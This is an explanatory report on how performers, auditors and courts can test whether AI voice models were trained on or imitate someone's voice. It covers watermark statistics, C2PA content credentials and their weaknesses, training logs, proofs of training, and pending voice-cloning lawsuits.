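Suppose that a model never trained on her marked recordings. The decoder will still return 32 bits for its output, perhaps with a strong preference for certain patterns. Because she drew her message at random, each of its bits has an even chance of matching the decoder's, whatever the decoder prefers. The probability that at least 26 of the 32 match is

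[(32 choose 26) + (32 choose 27) + … + (32 choose 32)] / 2³² = 1,149,017 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00027

or about 1 in 3,700. Twenty-six bits is 81 percent of the message, roughly the average that Li and colleagues recovered from AudioLDM2 after full fine-tuning on VCTK. After adapter fine-tuning, the average was between 22 and 23 bits, and at least 22 bits match by chance 2.5 percent of the time.

This solves the comparison-group problem of ordinary membership tests, because the comparison group is now the messages that the performer could have drawn but didn't. Zhang and colleagues accept watermarking the training data as one of three sound ways to prove that a model was trained on it.

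An auditor cannot treat matches in several outputs from one model as independent evidence, because the performer drew only one random message. If two outputs each match 26 bits, multiplying 0.00027 by itself gives a chance of about 1 in 14 million, which overstates the evidence. For example, the model's voice might happen to make the decoder return nearly the same bits every time. If those bits match her message by luck in one output, they will match in the next hundred as well.

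The auditor should instead combine the outputs before comparing them with the message, for example by taking the most common value of each bit across 100 clips. This leaves a single string to compare, with a false positive rate of 0.00027 at 26 matches. Combining the outputs can also cancel random errors, which makes a real mark easier to read.

More random draws provide more independent evidence. Bouaziz and colleagues drew a separate label for each key, so their ten keys are ten trials even on a single model. *RepoMark* (2025) applies the earlier idea of publishing one take at random to computer code. The versions of each file differ in their variable names, and the auditor adds up the ranks of the published versions. With 20 files and 10 versions of each, the total should be about 110 if the model did not train on them. A total of 70 or less would then happen by chance only about once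 in 1,000 tests.

A performer could give every recording its own message, but the recordings would then not share one consistent shift for a model to learn. A longer message shared by all her recordings would avoid this, but Li and colleagues tested LambdaMark only up to 48 bits, and sound quality fell at that length.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor tests only one message. If 10,000 performers had registered messages and someone compared a model's output with all of them, two or three would match at least 26 bits by chance. The performer also has to commit to her message before anyone decodes the output, because someone who picks the message afterwards can always get a perfect match.

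### Limits

Greene could mark every programme he makes from now on, but his years of *Morning Edition* recordings would remain unmarked, and a developer could train on those alone. If the developer used both, the marked programmes might be a small part of the recordings used.

The share of marked data matters even more in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues cite research on text in which a watermark remained detectable when as little as 5 percent of the training text was marked. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) reports that an earlier method for auditing images and other data required the owner to mark 1 to 10 percent of the training set, and it calls smaller shares a major challenge. One percent of Alania-2's real speech would be almost 18 hours, while its average speaker supplied about five minutes. None of the speech watermarks described here has a published test on pretraining at that scale.

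A union or an agency could increase the share of training data that carries a given mark by putting the same mark in all its members' recordings. A match would then be evidence that the developer had trained on some of those recordings, but not that it had used any particular performer's voice.

The mark can also reach a model indirectly. Fans might repost marked clips, or a developer might train on synthetic speech from another company's model that had learned the mark. *TextSeal* uses this effect to detect when one text model has trained on another's outputs. For speech, it would complicate the interpretation of a match, since nine tenths of Alania-2's training data came from a larger model. A match would show that marked material or something derived from it had reached the model, but the developer might never have handled the performer's own files.

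Someone else may also have marked the same files. A broadcaster could add its own watermark before distribution, which might weaken the performer's or leave two valid marks in one recording. A stranger could download her old, unmarked recordings, add a mark and repost them, then use the mark to make a claim over any model trained on the copies. The mark identifies whoever knows the secret message, who may not be the speaker. To show that she marked the recordings first, the performer would need a record of the message and the original files, dated before release.

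## Signed records of origin, consent and use

Content credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, usually stored inside the file. They can provide the dated record a performer needs to show that she marked her recordings first. They follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Developers can also keep their own records, such as lists of training files and logs of requests. If these records exist and are accurate, they can show directly what membership tests and attribution methods only estimate.

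### How a content credential works

A credential is built from assertions, which are statements about a file, such as which software created it, what someone changed or which other files went into it. Software lists a hash of each assertion in a claim. A hash is a short string computed from data, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 method, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. The software then signs the claim with a secret key. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, defines a manifest as the assertions, the claim and the signature together. A file that has passed through several tools can contain several manifests.

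One assertion holds a hash of the file itself:

h = SHA-256(every byte of the file outside the excluded ranges)

The software has to exclude some bytes, because the manifest is part of the file and cannot contain a hash of itself.

A program called a validator checks the record by recalculating h and the hashes of the assertions, then verifying the signature with the signer's public key. If someone has replaced the speech in the file, h no longer matches. If they also replace h, the signature fails, and only the holder of the secret key can make a new one.

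Anyone can generate a key, so the validator must also check whether the signer is trusted. A certificate ties the key to a named company or product, and C2PA keeps a list of authorities whose certificates validators should accept. C2PA (2025) describes a similar list for time-stamp authorities, which certify that a signature existed at a certain time. The format covers sound as well as pictures, and version 2.3 added support for OGG Vorbis audio.

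### From a recording session to an advertisement

Suppose that an actor records twenty minutes of speech in a studio. With her permission, a company fine-tunes a model on the recordings, and an advertising agency uses the cloned voice in a video. If every tool supported content credentials, the records might look like this:

| Step | What the record contains | What a viewer can check | What the viewer has to take on trust |
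|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The recording software signs the file's hash and its own name. The actor can add her identity and a statement about training. | The sound has not changed since signing | The voice is hers, and a person was speaking |
| Cloning | The company files her consent and a list of the recordings it used, normally in its own systems. | Nothing | The company had her consent and used only these recordings |
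| Generation | The company's software signs the new clip as AI-generated. | Which company's software signed the clip | Which recordings shaped the voice |
| Editing | Editing software signs the video and lists the clip, music and pictures as ingredients. | Which signed files the editor declared | The list is complete |
| Publication | The platform keeps the manifests, turns them into a label or deletes them. | Whatever is left | The platform read the manifests correctly |

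The public record has a gap at the cloning step. A manifest describes a media file, but fine-tuning turns the actor's recordings into an adapter, which the company can use to generate any number of clips. The company could list her recordings as ingredients of every clip, but a viewer could not confirm the list. Zero-shot cloning links a recording to an output more directly, because the reference clip is an input to that particular output. C2PA's format lets software list the reference clip as an ingredient, although a company may not want to publish it.

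A viewer who inspects the finished advertisement could learn that the voice is synthetic and whose software generated it, but not necessarily whose voice it imitates.

### What a signature proves

Since version 2.0 of the C2PA standard, the signature on a claim has identified an application, service or device, not a person. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* distinguishes "created" assertions, which the signing tool makes itself, from "gathered" ones, which it passes on without attesting to them. An actor's name would normally be a gathered assertion.

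For people and organisations, C2PA recommends specifications from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). This group is part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, and it approved version 1.3 of its specifications in 2026, according to *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026). CAWG's *Identity Assertion* lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and attach it to a file produced by or for them. A news organisation can sign with its own certificate, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* explains. An individual can use an identity claims aggregator, a service that gathers evidence of the person's identity and signs a summary.

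The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that an aggregator's valid signature proves only that someone who controls a certain identifier signed the summary. Anyone can create one type of identifier, so the Initiative's software trusts only aggregators on an approved list. Even with a trustworthy aggregator, the named person certifies their own role in making the content, as Yakoa (2025) noted in a proposal to extend the format. Someone who cloned Greene's voice could accurately sign the result as its producer, under their own verified name, and every check would succeed.

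A recorder that signs whatever its microphone picks up would also sign a synthetic voice played through a loudspeaker, and the signature would correctly show that this device made the recording. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the more general point that a valid signature shows which key signed the metadata and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statements in it are true.

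### "Do not train" statements

A performer can use another CAWG assertion to state that training AI models on a file is allowed, not allowed or allowed under certain conditions. C2PA (2026) says that its own specification contains no such statement and that it considers the subject out of scope, although people sometimes attribute the assertion to C2PA.

Hardly any news publishers use the assertion. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, looked for it in images from 502 publishers. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* lists IPTC itself as the only publisher that used it.

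Anyone can still train on the file, so the assertion works only if it reaches a developer who chooses to respect it. Alania-2's real speech came from YouTube, which removed the credentials from a test video in 2025. If YouTube does the same to other uploads, a developer collecting recordings there could truthfully report that none of them carried an objection. A developer's software may also look for objections in a different format. An early draft from the web standards body W3C lists four competing vocabularies for opting out of AI uses and cites an analysis that found such vocabularies divergent and fragmented.

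Zero-shot cloning involves no training, so an actor who wants to forbid it also has to address the use of her recordings as inputs. Permission to clone a voice has to be more detailed, specifying for example which products may use the voice, for how long and to say what. The three CAWG specifications in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's registry cover identity, general metadata, and training and data mining, but none is a licence for a voice. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Creator Assertions Working Group* lists regular meetings of a task force on consent, so a more suitable assertion may follow.

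### Missing records

A file can lose its credentials before anyone uploads it. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that a video from OpenAI's video generator Sora kept its credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved by right-clicking.

Platforms then remove many of the credentials that remain. In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a Sora video, confirmed that it had credentials and posted it to eight social platforms using default settings. All eight deleted the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to open. The Post tested only one video, but the same result on all eight platforms suggests that deletion was normal at the time, even on platforms whose owners help to run C2PA.

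A platform can read a credential, label the post and then delete the credential, so other tests have measured labelling. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. Indicator ran a smaller audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

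Labelling depended heavily on which generator made the content. IPTC pointed out in its summary that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit. Meta's own generator apparently added no content credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The generator used an older metadata field, which Instagram recognised in some images and other platforms missed. All these tests used pictures or video, so they don't show how podcast services or messaging apps treat signed audio.

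Most files on news sites never had credentials or lost them before reaching readers. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found credentials on 0.54 percent of 7,350 images from 477 news sites in November. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, publishers strip metadata from photographs, as do the delivery networks that resize them for the web.

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 15 of 6,845 images had a manifest in an earlier run of the same survey, in July. Thirteen manifests were valid, one image had changed after signing, and one certificate had expired. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, so many of the manifests probably marked AI-generated pictures instead of authenticating photographs.

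So few records are in circulation that a missing one is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose an investigator thinks a picture on a news site has a 50 percent chance of being fake. Even if fakes never had credentials, and genuine pictures had them as often as in the November survey, finding none would only raise that chance to 50.1 percent.

### Records that pass or fail wrongly

Even when a record is present, it can mislead. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA standard and several validators. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes purposes such as legal evidence.

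People can misuse or steal the keys used to sign these records. Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. But the standard doesn't require validators to check for revoked certificates. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested the image in 2026, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. Two parties in a dispute could each produce an official-looking result that supported their side.

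The excluded ranges can also cover more than the manifest. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put a photograph's location in an excluded range so that users could remove it for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning. A valid signature covers only the bytes that went into the hash, though a viewer may reasonably assume that it covers everything on the screen.

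Time-stamps have a similar weakness. The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. Because an honest authority certifies only the current time, a replacement should only make a file look newer. This could still hurt a performer who needs to prove that her marked recording came before someone else's. She can protect herself by keeping a copy of the original file and time-stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues also propose putting time-stamped statements among the signed assertions, where nobody could replace them unnoticed.

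Some records can expire before a dispute over a voice is resolved. Under C2PA's specification, validators can check a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted time-stamp, but this doesn't always work in practice. An image from a pilot programme of Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

C2PA certifies products through a conformance programme, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine the source code. Google adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of the standard. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the researchers' concerns.

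### Recovering a lost record

If a platform deletes the manifest from a file, someone can still recover it if a company keeps a copy in a database and the sound or picture can be linked to that copy. Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) calls this link a soft binding, as opposed to the hard binding of a hash. The link can be a watermark that carries an identifier, if the watermark survives the platform's compression. It can also be a fingerprint, a short description computed from the sound or picture so that slightly altered copies get similar results.

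A watermark needs enough bits to give every file its own identifier. A database of 100 million files would need at least 27 bits, plus spare bits to correct errors, so AudioSeal's 16 bits would be too few.

Fingerprints can match the wrong file, and the risk grows with the size of the database, as it does with a roster of voices or faces. With 100 million records, even one false match per billion comparisons would link roughly one in ten unregistered files to somebody else's record. Checking the hash wouldn't reveal the mistake, because once the platform had compressed the file, the hash would fail for a correct match too.

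An attacker can also exploit a fingerprint's tolerance for small changes. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites research on soft-binding collisions, in which specially made content inherits the record of a legitimate file. An attacker might only need to replace one sentence of a long interview with cloned speech. The fingerprint could still match, and the lookup would return the credentials of the genuine interview. A person therefore has to compare the suspect file with the original, which the database may not contain.

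### Inventories of training data

A useful inventory of training files would list each file's hash, source, date and licence, along with the training runs that used it. An auditor could then look up a leaked voice message by its hash, or a broadcaster's programme by its web address.

Looking up a person is harder. Alania-2's real speech consists of 598,213 short segments in 19,969 speaker clusters. An auditor who knew only what a performer sounded like would have to compare the performer's voice with every cluster. At the 0.45 percent false positive rate of the service's own voice check, about 90 clusters would match even if none of the recordings were hers. The auditor would then need the source of each recording to rule those matches out. A hash also stops matching if the developer has cut or converted the file, so an inventory should list the original files as well as the segments.

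An inventory has to cover every stage of training. Saygili and colleagues trained Alania-2 for about 64,000 steps on an earlier collection of 8,904 hours, then for 70,000 steps on the final 18,195 hours. A list of the final collection alone could omit a recording that had already affected the weights. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not record some early training settings, which suggests how easily such records become incomplete without any intent to conceal.

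### Checking consent

Alania-2's service requires every customer who clones a voice to state that they have the speaker's consent, and it stores this statement with the voice. For a professional clone, the speaker must also read aloud a random sentence. The sentence is one of about three million and expires after 15 minutes, so an old recording is very unlikely to contain the right words. The service checks the words with speech recognition software and uses a speaker embedding to check that the voice matches the uploaded recordings. In one live test, a different person's reading scored 0.20, below the threshold of 0.45, and the service rejected it within three seconds.

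An impostor could instead use a clone of the speaker's voice to read the sentence. The service refuses to generate any sentence that a customer is currently being asked to read, but it can't stop another company's software from doing so. Saygili and colleagues' instant clones had an average similarity of 0.66 to the real speaker. If the check uses the same kind of embedding, a clone of that quality would usually pass. The published error rates come only from real recordings, so they don't measure this risk.

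The service requires only the customer's statement for an instant clone. Anyone with a few seconds of a broadcaster's voice could therefore clone it by making a false statement. The record would still show afterwards which account made the statement and when. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge the gap and plan to add live verification for instant clones.

Privacy rules limit what such a service can keep. Alania-2's service deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training and does not store the speaker embeddings it computes for the check. This reduces the harm from a data leak, but a complainant who comes forward after a month can no longer compare her voice with the uploaded recordings. An investigator could still generate speech from the adapter if the customer has not deleted it.

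### Logging what went into an output

A log of the request is often the only direct evidence of zero-shot cloning. The log should include the account, time, text, model version and reference clip, along with a hash of the output to link the entry to a published file. The version matters because services change quickly. For example, Alania-2's service replaced its model on 11 October 2026 and added nine voices the next day.

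A company that doesn't want to store reference clips could store hashes of them. A hash would confirm that a customer had uploaded a particular file, but only if someone could produce an identical copy. Storing speaker embeddings instead would let an investigator search the log for a person's voice, but embeddings are biometric data, and the search would return false matches.

If the log also records the random seed, the company can run the request again and see whether it gets the same output. Saygili and colleagues did a similar check when they modified their software. After one change, all 23 test outputs were bit-for-bit identical to the originals. Another change altered the values very slightly, so an exact rerun may also require the original software.

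A correct log entry doesn't guarantee that the software used the input as intended. To save time, Alania-2's software reuses intermediate results when two requests begin in the same way. At first it did this regardless of which adapter each request needed, so a request for a fine-tuned voice could reuse results from the shared model. Saygili and colleagues, who have since fixed the fault, found that it affected all three fine-tuned outputs they checked. A log would have listed the right adapter for each output, even though part of the computation had not used it.

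### Attribution by design

In *Attribution-by-design*, Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) propose building music generators around such records. They distinguish the training set from the inference set, which contains the recordings users supply when they generate something. Users could base a song on particular recordings, and the artists would be paid each time. Morreale and colleagues prefer this to payments based on training because the recordings supplied are known, whereas training data attribution gives only uncertain estimates. But developers have to plan for this approach when they train the model, and in May 2026 Han and colleagues wrote that existing music generators did not support it.

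*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MixAudio, a generator of this kind. It accepts no text and produces stems, the separate parts of a track, such as guitar or bass. For each stem, the user supplies a short recording as a prompt, which is meant to determine the timbre and playing style. The user can also supply a mix of existing stems as context, which is meant to determine the harmony. The system logs both the prompt and the context.

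The researchers then tested whether the logged inputs had these effects. They replaced one input, kept the other and generated the stem again. They ran the same test on ACE-Step, a public music generator. Each cell in the table shows the similarity before and after the swap.

| Swap | Similarity measured | MixAudio | ACE-Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Timbre, to the new prompt | 0.63 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.85 |
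| New prompt | Timbre, to the old prompt | 0.92 → 0.64 | 0.88 → 0.70 |
| New context | Harmony, to the new context | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| New context | Harmony, to the old context | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.06 |

Unrelated clips scored about 0.66 for timbre and 0.02 for harmony, while a real stem and its own input scored about 0.92 and 0.20. By these measures, MixAudio followed both the prompt and the context. ACE-Step followed the prompt but largely ignored the context, so a payment scheme based on its logs would pay the context's owners for material that barely affected the output.

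With prompts from MixAudio's training tracks, both systems' outputs scored about 0.55 for similarity in style to their prompts. But ACE-Step's outputs also scored 0.12 against prompts from other tracks, compared with 0.01 for MixAudio's, so more of ACE-Step's resemblance was generic.

A log of inputs doesn't show when a model reproduces music memorized in training. To check for this, Kim and colleagues used four search methods to compare 994 generated stems with the training set, then listened to the 171 that at least one method flagged. In 32 cases, the output reproduced a training recording that was not listed as its input. In 31 of these, that recording was a second copy of the one used as the prompt, so the log already listed the right owner. The company had registered these recordings twice, often because they had arrived through two contracts.

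In the remaining case, the log did omit the owner of a reproduced recording. The reproduction recurred in all eight new attempts with the same inputs and in none of eight without the context, so the context seems to have triggered the memorized material. One case in 994 is a low rate, but the true rate could be higher because nobody listened to the stems that no method flagged, and the audit left out bass and drums. The researchers' own search method, which compares compositions, found 29 of the 32 cases, while a general-purpose audio embedding found one.

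Vocals were never prompts or outputs in these experiments, so the results don't directly apply to voices, but the swap test would be easy to adapt. An operator could rerun a logged request with another person's reference clip in place of Greene's and check whether the speaker similarity moved to that person. If the output still sounded like Greene, the resemblance would have to come from the model's weights or the remaining inputs.

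### Proving what a model was trained on

Outsiders have to trust the company that keeps an inventory or a log. A company can at least make later changes detectable by publishing a commitment, a hash that fixes the contents of a list without revealing them. In a common design, the Merkle tree, software hashes every training file, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The company publishes that last hash with a date. It can later prove that a file was on the list by revealing one hash from each level of the tree. For Alania-2's 598,213 real segments, this would take 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

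If the tree's hashes are sorted, the company can also prove that a hash is absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes it would fall between. This rules out only an identical file, because a copy in another format, or the same speech cut at a different point, would have a different hash.

The commitment also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on the listed files and nothing else. To test this, the developer can save the model at many points during training, and an auditor can rerun randomly chosen stretches from the committed data to see whether the results match. If the developer used hidden recordings in k of n stretches and the auditor reruns r of them, the chance that the auditor picks at least one such stretch is

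1 − (n − k choose r) / (n choose r)

If a developer hid recordings in a tenth of the n stretches of training, an auditor who reruns 30 stretches at random has about a 96 percent chance of choosing at least one that contains them, when n is large. If all the hidden recordings were in a single stretch, an auditor who reruns r stretches has only an r/n chance of choosing it, and would have to rerun 95 percent of the training to have a 95 percent chance. Random checks are therefore poorly suited to finding five minutes of one speaker's recordings. Reruns also differ slightly because of rounding in the hardware, which could hide the effect of a little extra data.

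A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids the reruns. The developer's software produces a mathematical proof that a committed model resulted from a stated training procedure on committed data, and an auditor can check the proof without seeing the model or the data. Producing the proof is slow. Kaizen, a proof system published in 2024, took about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Alania-2 has 488 million weights and went through about 138,000 steps. Even at the speed Kaizen reached on the much smaller model, proving those steps one after another would take almost four years. Newer systems may be faster, but they would need to be much faster to make such a proof practical.

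Even a complete proof would cover only a list of hashes, so someone would still have to establish whose voices were in the files. The proof would also apply to only one model. An auditor of Alania-2 would need records of VoxCPM2's training as well, because VoxCPM2 generated most of the speech used to train Alania-2.

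## What the results allow an auditor, a court or a regulator to conclude

Most people who suspect that a company used their voice have only a published clip. They may later be able to query the model, and a lawsuit or an official investigation may provide access to its weights or training records. What they can conclude depends on which of these they can examine.

### An audit by level of access

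| Access | Question it can answer | Evidence to get first | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published clip | Does it sound like the person and, sometimes, which system made it? | The original file, with any watermark or content credentials | Whether anyone trained on the person's recordings |
| Queries to the model | Did someone fine-tune it on the person's recordings? | A secret mark that the person put in the recordings, if there is one | Most uses in pretraining, and influence |
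| Weights | How much did fine-tuning change the voice? | The base model and any separate adapter | Reference clips, and where the recordings came from |
| Training records and request logs | Which files went into the model or the request? | The file list for the voice in dispute | Whether the records are complete |

An investigator who has only a clip needs to save it immediately, because accounts disappear and platforms strip credentials. A watermark or signed record may identify the system that made the clip, so the investigator knows whom to ask for logs. The similarity score is less urgent, and it should come with scores for unrelated people with the same type of voice.

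If an auditor can query the service, the first thing to look for is a planted mark, because the mark's owner chose its message at random and can calculate the chance of a false match. If there is no mark, the auditor can try a speaker-level membership test, provided the service accepts reference clips and there are comparable speakers to test. If the service offers only a fixed set of voices, queries may only produce more samples to compare.

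An auditor with the weights can compare the voice with and without the adapter to determine how fine-tuning influenced it, but not how pretraining did.

Someone who has the training records should read them before running any test. The file list for the disputed voice should be read first, before the request logs and the pretraining inventory, because it is short and the most likely to explain the resemblance. Tests can then be used to check the records. If a membership test strongly flags a narrator who is missing from the list, the auditor has a reason to ask what else is missing.

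### A narrator's case, and evidence counted twice

Suppose that a narrator thinks an audiobook company fine-tuned its synthetic voice on her recordings. A publisher she used to work for has sold part of its catalogue to the company, and on that basis she puts the chance at 10 percent. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

An expert compares a published clip with her recordings, using a speaker embedding network. The test flags 80 percent of voices that companies made from the narrator being tested, and 5 percent of other voices. It flags this one. The odds change as follows:

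odds after = odds before × P(match | used) / P(match | not used)

The starting odds are 1 to 9, and the test multiplies them by 0.80/0.05 = 16, which brings the chance to 64 percent.

The expert then generates new samples through the company's website and tests them with the same network, which flags them too. Multiplying by 16 again would give 97 percent. But the right multiplier takes the first match into account:

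P(second match | first match, used) / P(second match | first match, not used)

If the first match was false, the network probably places her voice close to that of the actor the company really hired, and it will probably do so again with new samples of her voice. If 60 percent of false matches and 90 percent of true ones repeat, a second match multiplies the odds that the match is true by only 1.5. The table shows this for 1,000 narrators in the same position.

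| | Recordings used | Recordings not used | Chance that the company used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After the first match | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| After the second, if it were independent | 64 | 2 | 97% |
| After the second, from the same network | 72 | 27 | 73% |

The same problem can affect a membership test. Cai and colleagues' speaker-level test also scores the similarity of speaker embeddings, so if it uses the same network as the first comparison, the same voice may cause a false result in both. A network trained on different data provides a better check. Kato found that two networks never agreed on a false match for an invented voice.

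Her starting figure of 10 percent could have counted the same evidence a third time. She based it on the catalogue sale, but if she had picked out the company because a friend heard her in its advertisements, the figure would already include the resemblance, and the first test would partly repeat it.

She should next ask which titles the publisher sold. If the company used her recordings, her books are almost certainly among those titles. If it didn't, we can assume a 20 percent chance that they are among them anyway. Finding them there would multiply the odds that the company used her recordings by five, raising the probability from 73 to 93 percent, a far larger increase than the second similarity test produced. She should also read her old contract, since it may have allowed the sale.

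### What performers have to prove

The narrator's tests were all about training. In several of the current lawsuits, the performer may not need to prove training at all.

Kenjiro Tsuda asked the Tokyo District Court to order TikTok to delete 188 videos with a narrator who sounded like him. The court dismissed the claim on 30 September 2026 because the videos were already gone (Amber V, 2026, *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*). But it held that publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their identity, can protect a voice. Japan's Supreme Court had recognised such rights for names and portraits in 2012.

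Tech Times UK's *Jujutsu Kaisen Star's Voice Allegedly Cloned for 188 TikTok Videos* (2026) reports that the court did not decide whether the videos infringed Tsuda's rights or contained a clone of his voice. The court therefore relied on neither resemblance nor evidence of training. Yamaguchi quotes a sentence from the judgment that calls exploiting the appeal of Tsuda's voice "an infringement of publicity rights". Because the claim failed, that sentence is probably better read as a statement of the rule, although it sounds more like a finding against the uploader.

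That rule concerns the use of a voice for its commercial appeal and doesn't mention training. TikTok had argued that the uploader trained the AI on a friend's voice. Whose voice was used for training is irrelevant if the rule covers voices that merely sound like a performer's, but it could decide the next case if the rule covers only the performer's own voice. A recording of the friend would make TikTok's claim easy to check, because a voice made from his recordings should sound at least as much like him as like Tsuda.

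Much of the other evidence was not acoustic. The account was called "Nanami", like one of Tsuda's best-known characters, and The Straits Times' *Japanese anime actor fights TikTok over AI voice cloning* (2026) reports that its profile picture resembled him. According to Cayanan's *Voice Actor Kenjirō Tsuda Sues TikTok for Alleged, Unauthorized Generative AI Use* (2026), TikTok replied that most comments were about the content and that the voice had not attracted viewers. Yamaguchi reports that viewers often noted the similarity. A speaker embedding can't be used to determine whether a voice attracts customers, because that depends on the audience.

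**David Greene** has also been able to proceed with his case against Google without proving how the company made its podcast host. Google had moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law governed it, but Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to California's state courts on 23 July 2026 (Vondran, *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*, 2026). According to *Google suffers another legal setback* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), the judge found that the claims concerned outputs that sound like Greene, not the inputs used for training. The order, *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026), quotes Greene's allegation that Google made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used".

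In October the state court overruled Google's demurrer, as Coats reported. In a demurrer, the defendant argues that a complaint would fail even if every fact it alleges were true, so the ruling is not evidence of what Google trained on.

Greene's two publicity claims, one under a California statute and the other under common law (law made through judges' decisions), may need different proof. In Bette Midler's case against Ford, which had used another singer's voice, the federal appeals court held that the statute protected only her actual voice. She won under common law, which the court said forbids deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A state court need not follow that reading. If it does, evidence that a model was trained on Greene's voice will matter more for his statutory claim, and evidence that the imitation was deliberate will matter more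 for his common-law claim.

Seven Illinois narrators and journalists who sued Google and Meta in May 2026 have to prove that the companies used their voices in training. Similar suits were filed against other technology companies. Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects someone's voiceprint. *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), from the plaintiffs' law firm, Loevy & Loevy, alleges that Google trained its voice models on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech and that the plaintiffs' voiceprints are now "encoded in the parameters".

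The plaintiffs need to show that their recordings were in the training data. The complaint alleges this partly "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but can't yet prove it from their own knowledge. Outside tests are unlikely to help much, because recordings leave only a faint trace in large pretrained models.

The plaintiffs also have to show that training collected something the law counts as a voiceprint. The complaint cites Google's own research, which describes audio tokens that capture "speaker characteristics". This is a reasonable argument about how the software processes a recording, but it is much less clear whether the finished weights contain a voiceprint of each speaker. A model's ability to imitate a plaintiff from a short clip wouldn't prove that they do, since such models can also imitate people they never trained on. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this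 with the Voicebox design, and Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) names Voicebox among Meta's models.

A similar question arose in a separate Illinois-law case against Meta. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that the judge let the case continue because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained a woman's recordings in a way that could identify her.

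Google and Meta asked the courts in late July to dismiss the narrators' suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Judges generally assume the alleged facts are true at that stage, so even a ruling for the narrators would not establish whose recordings the companies used.

Musicians led by Jason Isbell are suing Suno under the publicity laws of more than a dozen states over what happens when a user types an artist's name into its music generator. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) summarises Suno's defences from music trade reports. Suno argues that the prompt is the user's act, that its software replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre, that its training data has no field for artists' names, and that nobody owns a style.

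On 24 November the musicians amended their complaint, adding 16 acts and Suno's v6 model. Suno says it trained v6 only on licensed music, while the musicians say that v6 still imitates artists by name. The next day the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint". The denial was procedural, because the motion concerned the complaint that the musicians had just replaced. Suno can still move to dismiss the amended complaint.

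Both sides could be right about v6. The licensed music might include the plaintiffs' own songs, because a label may be able to license a recording without controlling the singer's publicity rights. Or the model might imitate the plaintiffs without having trained on their songs.

An auditor could test the genre defence without settling what Suno trained on. The auditor would generate a hundred songs with an artist's name in the prompt and a hundred with the genre description that Suno substitutes for the name. If the software replaces the name completely, the voices in the two sets should be equally close to the artist's. If the songs made with the name are clearly closer, the name still has an effect. Suno would have to supply the substitute descriptions, voluntarily or under a court order.

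### What discovery can reveal

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. In Greene's case, it could produce the hired actor's contract, the recordings from his sessions, Google's instructions to him, and the list of files used to build the host.

Records of the instructions people gave could establish intent, which no test of the model can. In Midler v. Ford Motor Co., the advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing and, when she refused, hired one of her former backing singers with instructions to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Comparing the recordings with software might have shown that the two singers sounded alike, but not that the agency had asked for the imitation.

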